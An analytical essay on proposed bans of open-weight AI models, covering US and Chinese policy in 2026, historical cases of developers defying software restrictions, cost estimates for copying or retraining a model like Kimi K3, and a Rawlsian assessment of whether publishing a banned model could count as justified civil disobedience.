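At the start of December 2026, no American law forbade anyone to publish, download or run an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise. The government had not imposed the sanctions that looked certain in July. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reported on 18 November that officials had "stopped short" of any punitive action against Chinese AI companies. The federal government had instead adopted a series of narrower measures.

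| Measure | What it does or would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Sets up voluntary testing of frontier models before release | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | In the House since 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models or their derivatives | Senate proposal in October |
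| Disclosure plan | Makes companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Commerce Department rules of 19 November | Require licences for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to Chinese firms | Issued |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the two bills. The defence bill would define derivatives broadly, to include any model that gets a substantial part of its weights or training data from a listed model, even through distillation or merging. Neither bill would restrict private use, but Zhou expects firms that sell to the government to drop Chinese models as a precaution. The government would also have to remove Chinese models from some of its own systems. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

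The administration may have chosen this roundabout approach partly for legal reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that the United States has no legal tool for regulating weights that are already published. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, so it is not clear how it would stop them from downloading a file that the company gives away. Politics also mattered. According to Reuters' sources, the administration liked the disclosure plan because it might discourage the use of Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing, which suggests that the letter's signatories had some influence. Trump's general dislike of regulation would probably have counted against a ban even without them.

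The November rules may affect open-weight development more than the bills do. Chinese laboratories had trained models on rented machines in other countries. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai's next flagship may slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing altogether. The rules are close to what Amodei had recommended, and they leave developers little to defy, because developers cannot republish a model that was never trained.

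A House committee report released in November mainly recommended stricter chip controls and building better American open models. Uren liked the second recommendation best. American companies had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap and good, and would presumably give them up more willingly for a domestic equivalent than under threat of punishment.

### China's proposal and the laboratories' response

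The Chinese government also had doubts about open release. In early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). CNAS (2026), another think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. Yet on 17 July President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" to be encouraged. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into that line, since Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech. Webster thought the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Cheung and Wang thought it was moving towards three tiers, with free release for basic models, a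 security review for frontier ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

In October the ministry published a draft that would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could restrict foreign use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so.

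By mid-November several laboratories had become more cautious, although the draft was not in force. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

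The ministry's proposal cannot explain all of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal, though after the ministry's July meeting with the company. Alibaba had kept some of its largest models closed in earlier years, presumably for commercial reasons. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, seemed to share the concern at a conference in November, where he predicted that models would soon reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Still, the timing of Tencent's and Moonshot's changes fits a response to the proposal, and companies that depend on the state's goodwill would probably not wait for the final text.

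Tencent and Moonshot satisfied the ministry by removing the abilities that worried officials, and they continued to release models. Alibaba did not use this method. Removing an ability may last longer than an ordinary safeguard, because anyone who wanted to use a model that never learned to attack networks for that purpose would have to teach it, which takes data and skill. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing material on such abilities from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

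None of the Chinese laboratories seems to have protested in public, but that is poor evidence that their engineers agreed with the ministry. An American company could sign a letter in July without fear of punishment, whereas a Chinese company would more likely object in a private meeting.

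## What developers would probably do under a ban

No government has yet enforced a ban on publishing model weights, so forecasts have to be based mostly on how programmers and companies responded to earlier restrictions.

| Case | What was restricted | Penalty | Main responses | Intermediaries | Software stayed available? | Rule survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1991–2000 | Export of encryption software | Up to 51 months in prison | Companies complied; books as a lawful workaround; lawsuit | MIT offered PGP to Americans only | Yes | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
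| DeCSS, from 1999 | Tools that unlock DVDs | Injunction, damages | Mass republication, lawsuits | Some sites removed it, others refused | Yes | Yes |
| youtube-dl, 2020 | Tool that saves videos | Removal from GitHub | Legal letter, edited code, reposting | GitHub removed it, then restored it | Yes | Yes, but the takedown failed |
| Gun files, from 2013 | Posting printable gun designs | Usually 5–10 years in prison in New Jersey | Publisher obeyed and sued; others republished | Facebook and Amazon blocked copies | Yes | Federal rule loosened; New Jersey's stands |
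| Tornado Cash, 2022–25 | Dealing with a mixer | Sanctions penalties; separate trials of its developers | Lawsuit, one academic's republication, some anonymous use | GitHub deleted the code; others froze funds | Yes, but use collapsed | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Sharing weights outside Meta's licence | Copyright claims | Anonymous leak; researchers' workaround | GitHub removed a download tool | Yes | Meta chose open release for Llama 2 |
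| SB 1047, 2024 | Releasing very large models with unreasonable risks | Fines based on training cost | Lobbying, talk of leaving | Hugging Face asked for changes | Unaffected | Vetoed |
| Age signals, from 2025 | Operating systems that don't ask for age | Up to $7,500 per child | Lobbying, a few refusals and exclusions | Little involved | Yes | Amended to exempt open source |
| Fable 5 order, 2026 | Foreigners' access to two closed models | Export-control penalties | Anthropic obeyed the same day | None needed | No, for 19 days | Withdrawn |

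Only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared, because one company held every copy on its own servers. In the other cases the software remained available, even where the rule stayed in force. DVD descramblers, for example, have been easy to get for a quarter of a century, although the law still bans them.

The cases are also a biased sample. Developers who quietly deleted their projects left nothing to write about, so compliance is probably more common than the table indicates.

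### What went with compliance and what with defiance

People named in a specific order nearly always obeyed it. Cody Wilson took the gun files down, and Eric Corley removed DeCSS from his site and linked to other people's copies instead. Named programmers who broke rules mostly did so when nobody was enforcing them, like the researchers who posted encryption code in the 1990s. They risked prison, presumably because they thought prosecution was unlikely. Alexandra Elbakyan of Sci-Hub is an exception, but she lives beyond the reach of the American courts that ruled against her.

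Having an employer or a business to protect made people even more cautious. Companies tended to do more than the law required. GitHub deleted the Tornado Cash code although it was not on the sanctions list, and Anthropic switched off its models for Americans as well as foreigners.

Copying was easy in every case of mass defiance, as with the disc key on Digg. The volunteers who proofread the PGP books broke no law, and having a lawful workaround probably kept some people from breaking the rules. No such workaround exists for a large model. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Muffett predicted, presumably as a joke, that people would be printing model weights on T-shirts by 2026. At a generous 5,000 bytes a page, the published files of Kimi K3 would fill about 312 million pages, compared with about 6,000 for PGP 5.0.

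Living abroad helped developers only if the government there disagreed with the ban. Norwegian prosecutors charged Jon Johansen over DeCSS, and Dutch investigators arrested Alexey Pertsev over Tornado Cash.

Finally, programmers defended software that they thought was harmless or good. They rallied behind software for encryption and playing DVDs but left the defense of the gun files mostly to gun-rights groups, although the cases differ in politics as well as danger. Connor Leahy withheld his replication of GPT-2 because he worried about later models, though no law required him to. AI divides programmers more than encryption did, which makes the size of any revolt hard to predict.

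### What developers have told surveyors

No researcher seems to have asked developers whether they would break a ban on AI models. The nearest surveys ask what governments and laboratories ought to do. Zhang et al. (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 68 per cent wanted safety given higher priority, and a strong majority wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. Respondents disagreed about how much to disclose about new models, according to the newsletter summary *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*. The answers are several years old, and a review by one's own university is much milder than a ban.

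*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports views on whether governments should ban AI, but only AI that would have experiences of its own. AI researchers averaged −0.91 and the public −0.13, on a scale that appears to run from −2 to 2. The researchers favoured developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79). In an older survey of over 200 American computer science professors, summarised by CoinGeek, most favoured a new federal agency for AI and 22 per cent favoured a global body or treaty. Both results are consistent with a profession that accepts regulation but dislikes bans.

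Opinion on open models is more one-sided, at least among people who comment publicly. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* reviewed public comments on the subject and found that almost all the organisations asking for bans or severe limits were non-profits focused on AI safety. People who file comments are not typical, but developers do have something to lose. In May 2026, 1,494 developers told SlashData and Mozilla that they were adding AI features to their software, and 79 per cent of them were using open models.

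Volunteers who write ordinary open-source software are less united. *You can contribute if you* (2026) examined projects' rules on code written with AI. Among the projects that prohibit it, 16 cite the unclear copyright status of the output and 8 reject AI on principle because of its effects on society and nature. Maintainers who refuse AI-written code are unlikely to risk prison to defy a ban on AI software.

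How developers behave under an existing AI law is perhaps better evidence than their opinions. The European Union's AI Act has imposed documentation duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with lighter duties for many open ones. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for references to the Act up to September 2026. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards, which describe each model, dataset or demonstration, 1,394 (0.033 per cent) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. On nine cards, developers argued that the Act or part of it did not apply to them, and one mistook a figure from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the law.

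Most of the repositories probably owe nothing under the Act, and others may comply without saying so, so their silence is not defiance. Many uploaders have probably never considered whether the Act applies to them, and at first they would pay no more attention to a ban. A few larger publishers did react. One announced that it was withdrawing two old image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements".

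The same study is relevant to the hope in the MIRI draft that people will report violations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged a breach of the Act. A single user started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

### A forecast by group

Suppose the United States, the European Union and their allies banned publishing, hosting or fine-tuning powerful open-weight models, with heavy fines for companies and prison for wilful violations. The percentages below are rough judgements.

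Companies would stop publishing the banned models almost at once (95 per cent confidence). They would lobby and sue before the ban took effect, and a few startups would move elsewhere. But even laboratories known for giving models away have yielded to milder pressure. Tencent and Moonshot, for example, reduced their models' hacking abilities before China's export rules were final.

Code hosts would delete the named files and probably many others (also about 95 per cent). Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, though no law required it. Nvidia, which agreed this year to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, sells chips under federal export controls, so it has more to lose from a dispute with the Commerce Department than an independent Hugging Face had.

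Most academics would comply too (85 per cent), because universities have lawyers, and they have grants and foreign students to protect. Academics would still complain, with good reason. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internal workings needed the weights. A handful of professors would publish something near the legal boundary with a lawyer's help, as Matthew Green did with the Tornado Cash code, and they would probably pick a case they expected to win.

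Volunteer maintainers are harder to predict. Few publish models, but many more look after general programs that load and run any model, which a carelessly drafted ban might cover. Most would probably drop support for banned models or wait for legal advice, while a vocal minority would publicly refuse to comply (65 per cent). If the ban covered ordinary programs, as the age-signal law covered hobbyists' operating systems, more maintainers would refuse.

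Some pseudonymous hobbyists would certainly keep and share banned models. There is about a 95 per cent chance that anyone determined to find a popular model could still do so a year after the ban. It is much less clear how many people would take part, and even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten would be unreliable. Many are already preparing without a ban. In November 2026 bloggers were urging one another to download models because they feared that Nvidia might close or reshape Hugging Face, although both companies denied it.

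Developers abroad would follow their own governments (80 per cent). In a country that had joined the ban, they would divide roughly as above. In a country that had not joined, most would keep publishing legally, and the ban would have little effect on them beyond cutting them off from American hosts and customers.

### Copying, running and replacing Kimi K3

A ban could fail to remove a model such as Kimi K3 and still prevent its successor. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the model's files as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Copying them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second, or about a day and a half on a home connection a tenth as fast.

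Running K3 is expensive. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token it produces. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported an estimate that just loading it takes about eight of AMD's MI355X data-centre chips, in a server costing at least $100,000. Serving many users might take 64 chips or more. One enthusiast got K3 to work on a laptop and eventually reached 16 seconds per token. At that speed, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens takes nearly two hours.

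Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the hourly cost of an MI355X at $1.50 for a very large cloud company that owns the chips, so eight cost $12 an hour, or about $8,600 a month, before the owner's profit. But cloud companies would be among the first to obey a ban. Willison reported that seven providers were already selling access to K3 on the day of its release, and ordinary users would lose all of them under a ban.

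Training a model equal to K3 would take far more computation than either. Any figure for K3's own training is a guess, but a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Assuming Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times the MIRI draft's cap on new models.

Epoch AI converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the chips' actual speed and multiplying by the hourly price. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a third of that speed and $2 an hour, the run would take about 17 million chip-hours and cost about $34 million. This estimate excludes failed attempts. Asked about a reported $4.6 million for an earlier model, Moonshot's chief executive said the figure was not official and that "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot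 AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

A hobbyist with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 120 years for the same run. Scher and colleagues' own timings for such a cluster are about a third as long, because they seem to assume that the chips always run at full speed.

Smaller models cost less to train, but still more than most volunteers could afford. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. At $2.26 an hour, SemiAnalysis's price for the newer B300, the run would cost about $1.9 million. A determined group might raise the money, but it would still need a data centre, which the MIRI draft would put under inspection.

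Volunteers could therefore preserve K3 for decades but could hardly replace Moonshot as a source of new models. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, similarly argues that if new releases of Chinese models stopped, Western products built on them would keep working but fall behind.

### Cheaper training, scattered computers and other governments

The most serious weakness in this arithmetic is that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality keeps falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that it drops threefold each year. At that rate, after four to five years of progress, one 16-chip cluster could train a model as good as K3 in a year. But the progress comes from research, much of which the MIRI draft would forbid, and by then an unrestricted industry would have moved far beyond K3. Reports of very cheap models also make that point seem nearer than it is. SiliconANGLE (2025) compares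 a reported $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with the hundreds of millions or billions that American laboratories spend, but the DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run, while the American sums include much else.

Developers could in principle train a model on scattered computers instead of in a data centre. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines that some thirty contributors supplied across three continents. Others have since trained larger models this way. By the same rule of thumb, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the guess for K3. Matching K3 in a year would take about 120 of the 16-chip clusters, each worth around $500,000, even if slow connections wasted no computing time. An organiser would have to persuade all the clusters' owners to commit a crime, and any one of them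 could report it to an inspector.

A government that stayed out of the ban could do much more than volunteers. Smugglers already move chips across borders. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At Scher and colleagues' price, that would buy about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as the 120 clusters would contain.

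China is the state that matters most. In a statement translated by CSET, its commerce ministry called the American threats of July 2026 "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", so it is unlikely to enforce an American ban. But China has also drafted its own export controls. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, they would cover models that have two trillion parameters or more, were trained with 10²⁶ operations, or rank among the world's ten best. K3 would qualify on its size alone. If China stayed outside the treaty, it might therefore keep training frontier models but stop releasing their weights. That would defeat a halt to AI development and deprive foreign volunteers of new weights.

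### The argument that a ban would push AI out of sight

Gomes makes the fullest case that restriction backfires. He argues that if governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit their use. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people ignore rules against convenient software, but these employees risked only a reprimand, and most were presumably using websites, which a government can order closed.

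Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that US officials acknowledge they cannot realistically remove models that companies have downloaded and run themselves.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the main reply to the argument that under a ban only outlaws would have the banned models. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He notes that opponents of gun control make the same argument, but governments ban guns anyway, and public safety benefits. He argues that a criminal would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a big company's cloud, and the law can reach both. Driving dangerous models underground would also make them as unattractive to ordinary firms as stolen credit cards.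 He thinks the real gap is offshore providers, and proposes closing it by cooperating with China.

He is too confident about the criminals. The LLaMA weights spread from a forum, not from Hugging Face, and people can run small models on a laptop. He is closer to right about a model the size of K3, because few criminals own a server that can run it, though a hostile state would.

Gomes probably overstates how much oversight a ban would destroy. By his own account, popular programs already let people run models at home, where no cloud company can watch them, and few publishers on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. The loss to defenders is more concrete. Researchers now test open models in public and warn each other about them, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Under a ban, honest investigators would give up these models before attackers did.

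How much leakage matters depends on what the ban is for. If one copy of an existing model could help somebody start a pandemic, a ban that removes 99 per cent of copies leaves the danger in place, although it makes the model harder for a careless or impulsive person to find. A ban meant to slow the development of more capable models can succeed despite thousands of hidden copies, because keeping a copy doesn't produce a better model. One objection, made in an essay in Just Security, is that export controls "may buy time" but can no longer decide which country leads in AI. To supporters of a halt, buying time is most of the purpose, and a government with a hundred thousand chips threatens their plan much more than any number of hobbyists with hard drives.

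## Whether publishing a banned model would be civil disobedience, and when it could be justified

Some people would keep or share a banned model for convenience, but others would claim to be acting on principle and would probably compare themselves to civil-rights protesters. Whether their acts would count as civil disobedience is a separate question from whether they would be justified, since civil disobedience can be wrong and a secret act can be justified without being civil disobedience.

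### Rawls's definition and conditions

The standard account of civil disobedience comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester acts openly and gives fair notice. He may contest the charge in court, but he accepts the legal consequences, which shows that he respects the legal system even though he objects to part of it. He appeals to principles of justice that the majority shares, so group interest or self-interest alone isn't enough. A company that published a banned model mainly to protect its business would therefore not be engaged in civil disobedience.

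Rawls's definition of civil disobedience excludes two kinds of act that are common among programmers. The first is the test case, in which a person breaks a law only to get a court ruling and would stop if he lost. Matthew Green's republication of the Tornado Cash code was closer to a test case than to civil disobedience, and he denied breaking any law. The second is what Rawls calls "conscientious evasion", in which a person disobeys in secret for moral reasons. He doesn't mean the term as an insult, since his example is covert violation of a fugitive slave law.

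The theory covers only a nearly just democracy whose constitution the protester accepts. Rawls sees no difficulty about resisting a corrupt and unjust regime. Within a nearly just democracy, he sets three conditions for justified civil disobedience:

- The injustice is substantial and clear, preferably a violation of equal basic liberties. Rawls would leave most tax laws to ordinary politics, because judging them takes statistics, speculation and "plain hunch".
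- The protesters have made normal political appeals in good faith and failed. They need not have exhausted every legal means.
- The protesters have considered other groups with equally good claims. If all of them broke the law at once, they might damage the constitution that they all accept, so they should coordinate.

He adds in passing that one must take into account injury to innocent third parties. For a banned AI model, this may matter more than the three conditions.

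### Anonymity and refusing the penalty

Most of the later argument concerns people who hide their names or avoid punishment. *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden* (Brownlee, 2016) discusses the contractor who leaked documents about NSA surveillance and then fled abroad. Brownlee concludes that Snowden fails Rawls's test because he gave no notice and avoided trial, but she thinks the test is at fault. She argues that officials would have stopped him if he had given notice. She also argues that accepting punishment proves little, since protesters may accept it for tactical reasons or refuse it because the punishment is what they oppose. Her own test requires a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law that shows opposition to a law or policy and a desire for lasting change. She thinks Snowden meets it because he soon revealed his identity, explained his reasons and gave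 up his home.

William Scheuerman, a political theorist, also counts Snowden as a civil disobedient but stays closer to Rawls. As Brownlee reports his argument, a protester can respect the law and still refuse a secret or arbitrary trial, because taking part would help the government undermine the rule of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he also thinks it unreasonable to expect people to accept very long prison sentences. Josh Hawley's bill against Chinese AI carried up to 20 years in prison. A developer who published a model under such a law, explained why and then left the country might meet Scheuerman's conditions but would not meet Rawls's.

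Robin Celikates defines civil disobedience more broadly, to include any intentionally unlawful, principled and collective protest by which people try to change laws or institutions, provided it isn't military in character. He applies this definition to Anonymous, a loose network of hackers who hid their identities and overloaded company websites with traffic.

Delmas (2018) rejects both Rawls's account of civil disobedience and Celikates's in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* She argues that Rawls assumes a public forum, whereas companies control every place where people can speak online. But she thinks Celikates stretches the term beyond recognition, and that many members of Anonymous enjoy being villains and don't want the label. She prefers to sort principled digital lawbreaking into five types: vigilantism, whistleblowing, "guerrilla communication" such as parody websites, "electronic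 humanitarianism" such as giving dissidents tools against censorship, and electronic civil disobedience. Her best example of the last is the open access movement, which wants software and research to be free to everyone. She includes people who share files without thinking of themselves as protesters, because they collectively practise the freedom the movement demands, in large numbers.

### Four acts

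The verdicts in the table are inferences from these philosophers' definitions, because they were not writing about model weights. The printed book appears twice because its status depends on how a government drafts the ban.

| Act | Rawls | Brownlee | Delmas | Celikates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a banned model under one's own name | Yes, with notice and acceptance of the penalty | Yes, even without notice | Probably, as part of an open movement | Yes, if the protest is collective |
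| Publishing it anonymously | No | Only if the publisher owns up later | Usually uncivil, though perhaps justified | Possibly |
| Keeping a private copy | No, conscientious evasion at most | No | Probably not | No |
| Printing training code, if the ban exempts print | No, because it is legal | No | No | No |
| Printing training code, if the ban covers print | Yes, on the same terms as the first act | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the protest is collective |

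Even the named publisher is a doubtful case of civil disobedience because of his aim. Unlike a protester at a sit-in, who asks the majority to reconsider, a developer who uploads weights gives people the banned model immediately, whatever the majority decides. Samuel, in *Hacktivism and the Future of Political Participation*, calls this strategy "policy circumvention" and says it aims to nullify a law rather than change it. A developer can want both, so the test might be whether he would be satisfied with a public debate even if he lost it.

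Rawls also argues that protesters need not break the law they object to, and sometimes shouldn't. Someone who opposes a harsh treason law should not commit treason, but might break a trespass law instead. By the same reasoning, a developer could protest by sitting in a ministry's lobby, or by openly publishing a tiny model that is banned only because the limits are badly drawn.

Accounts of civil disobedience disagree most sharply about anonymous publication. For Rawls, protesters prove their sincerity by acting openly and accepting punishment, and the public cannot tell an anonymous idealist from a vandal or a foreign intelligence service. Samuel argues that real names, pseudonyms and complete anonymity carry different claims of accountability. A developer who has used one pseudonym for ten years can lose his reputation among other programmers, but strangers who might be harmed by the model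 have no way to hold him accountable. Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* puts anonymous, covert disruption in a separate category, which seems more honest than calling it civil disobedience.

Keeping a private copy is the easiest act to classify. It isn't civil disobedience, because nobody else learns of it. It could still have a political effect if millions of people did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that private refusals on that scale can come close to a public protest, but the public would first have to find out about them.

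If the ban exempts print, a book of training code is lawful, as the PGP book was. *Uncivil Obedience* (Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, 2015) describes a similar protest in 1993, when California motorists objected to the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit by driving in a way that broke no law but angered other drivers. The MIRI draft, however, would forbid publishing prohibited research in any form, which would make the book illegal. Publishing it would then fit the definitions of civil disobedience well, because the book has a named author and readers can follow its argument.

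### Arguments for defying a ban

The best argument for defiance is that a state restricts freedom of thought and speech, which Rawls counts among the basic liberties, when it forbids people to publish, teach or host research in a field. If so, his first condition could be met. Some hackers go further and consider every barrier to information illegitimate, as Himma reports in *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*. That view is too broad, since it would cover medical records and passwords. Like the free-speech argument in court, the more modest argument works best for papers and readable code, and less well for weights and training runs.

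Some developers would defy a ban because they fear concentrated power. If a law stopped the release of weights but let a few companies keep and sell stronger models, ordinary people would depend on those companies and on the officials who license them. Nathan Lambert and his co-author made a similar complaint about a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The fear is reasonable, but it applies less to a halt for everyone like the MIRI draft, which would also stop the companies from training new frontier models. To object to that kind of halt, a developer would have to argue that governments would cheat, or that the American and Chinese inspectors would have too much power.

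Those inspectors also raise the problem of exclusion. A programmer in Brazil or Kenya could not vote in either of the two countries that would at first control the research limits, and Rawls's theory is of little use to him because it concerns citizens addressing their own majority. Brownlee considers this a defect and wants an account that covers people who protest another society's laws. His exclusion would be less serious if the programmer's parliament had freely joined the treaty.

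American developers have a weaker claim to be excluded from the political system. Rawls thinks that the more favoured members of society, who find it easier to use that system, have a stronger obligation to uphold it than oppressed minorities do. Well-paid engineers whose employers talk to senators are clearly among the favoured. A volunteer maintainer without money or a lobbyist is somewhere between the two groups.

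### Arguments against

Publishing a dangerous model puts strangers at risk without their consent. It is non-violent in the ordinary sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Joseph Raz, points out that a legal strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism. Protesters at a sit-in bear most of the consequences themselves, by going to jail. If a published model helped someone start an epidemic, the people who died would have had no part in the dispute over the ban, and the developer's willingness to go to prison would not help them.

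Release also can't be undone, which weakens Rawls's answer to the complaint that civil disobedience puts private judgement above collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics call such disobedience arrogance or political blackmail. Rawls replies that each person must decide for himself, guided by the principles behind the constitution, and that the electorate is the final court of appeal. His reply depends on voters still being able to refuse what the protester wants. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, voters who reject the developer's argument still have to live with the model's release.

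Delmas's conditions for justified government whistleblowing raise a similar difficulty. The whistleblower must expose something serious that the public ought to know, take care to limit harm, and first try lawful ways of making it public. She thinks Snowden met these conditions and that WikiLeaks failed them when it published a mass of unedited Democratic Party emails. A developer can't black out the dangerous parts of a model the way an editor blacks out names. He could remove abilities before release, as Tencent did with Hy4, but if the result was harmless, he could probably ask for permission to publish it.

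Lawful opposition has also worked recently, which makes Rawls's second condition harder to meet. Opponents of SB 1047 won a veto, and California exempted open-source operating systems from its age-signal law before the law took effect. A developer who broke a ban in its first month could hardly claim that the majority would never change its mind. The developer would have a better case after ten years of rejected petitions, and a ban under the MIRI draft could last that long because the draft has no end date.

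Baggini, in *The Dangers of Digital Disobedience*, worries that online protest is so easy that people forget how hard it was to establish the rule of law. This is a fair point about the users who posted the disc encryption key on Digg, but it applies less to someone who faces prison for publishing a banned model.

Supporters of release often argue that somebody else will publish the model anyway. If a model is already on many servers, one more copy adds almost nothing to the danger, so the harm argument against publishing that copy is weak. But the first person to publish cannot use this defence, and the judge in the DeCSS case rejected a version of it.

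### How far encryption is a precedent

Programmers who defended defying the ban would almost certainly cite PGP, the encryption program. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, calls the "crypto controversy" one of the first cases of digital civil disobedience. Delmas accepts that terrorists use the same encryption tools as dissidents, but sees this as a "dual use" problem in the technology that doesn't make it wrong to provide the tools.

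Her answer is convincing for encryption because the harms are limited. A criminal with PGP can hide a conversation, but he still has to commit the crime by other means, and police can still follow him or question his associates. Encryption also protects the user's privacy, a liberty that most people recognise. With some AI models, people fear that one user could kill a very large number of people, and the benefits to other users, however many, don't obviously make up for that.

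Whether publishing a banned model could be justified depends heavily on the probability that it would enable a catastrophe. Suppose, as a made-up example, that publishing a model carried a one in 100,000 chance of enabling a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, and it is hard to see how a protest could justify that. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be a hundredth of a death, and many ordinary products are more dangerous. Nobody can measure the real probability for a new model with anything like this precision.

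IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes experts as divided over whether catastrophic risks from AI will materialise, and when or how severely. This disagreement makes it harder to call a ban a clear injustice, so it does not give everyone grounds to defy one. Rawls wanted civil disobedience to target wrongs that people can recognise without an informed study of effects, and judging whether a ban on weights is necessary requires such a study.

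According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin thought that civil disobedience by anti-nuclear protesters was unjustifiable to the extent that it rested on judgements about policy rather than principles of political morality. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and that protesters may pursue the common good. Goodin's view would support civil disobedience by a developer who thinks a ban is foolish as well as unjust, but it would equally support civil disobedience by opponents of AI.

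If the danger is uncertain, it matters how much harm each possible mistake would do. A developer who wrongly obeys loses time, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. If he wrongly publishes, people may die and nobody can withdraw the files. The appeals court in the gun-files case compared permanent harm with delay in much the same way. The comparison favours obedience while a court or legislature is reviewing the ban. It favours obedience less strongly if the ban lasts for decades, because a delay that long may also lead to deaths, for instance by holding back medical research.

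Defiance therefore seems easiest to justify when a carelessly drafted ban covers a model similar to ones the public has used for years without disaster. The publisher would need to use his own name, have tried to change the rule first, and be able to point to that record of safe use. For a model that credible testers say would help someone make a biological weapon, the case against publication looks overwhelming, even if other experts disagree. Most of the models people would argue about fall between these two cases.

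### Disobedience against AI companies

Under Rawls's third condition, if one minority may break the law, so may any other that has suffered a similar injustice and has appealed in vain. Since every group is tempted to think its own grievance is the strongest, he advises groups to presume that their claims are equal. A developer who defies a ban because he thinks the danger is exaggerated must therefore take seriously the claims of people who break the law because they think the danger is real.

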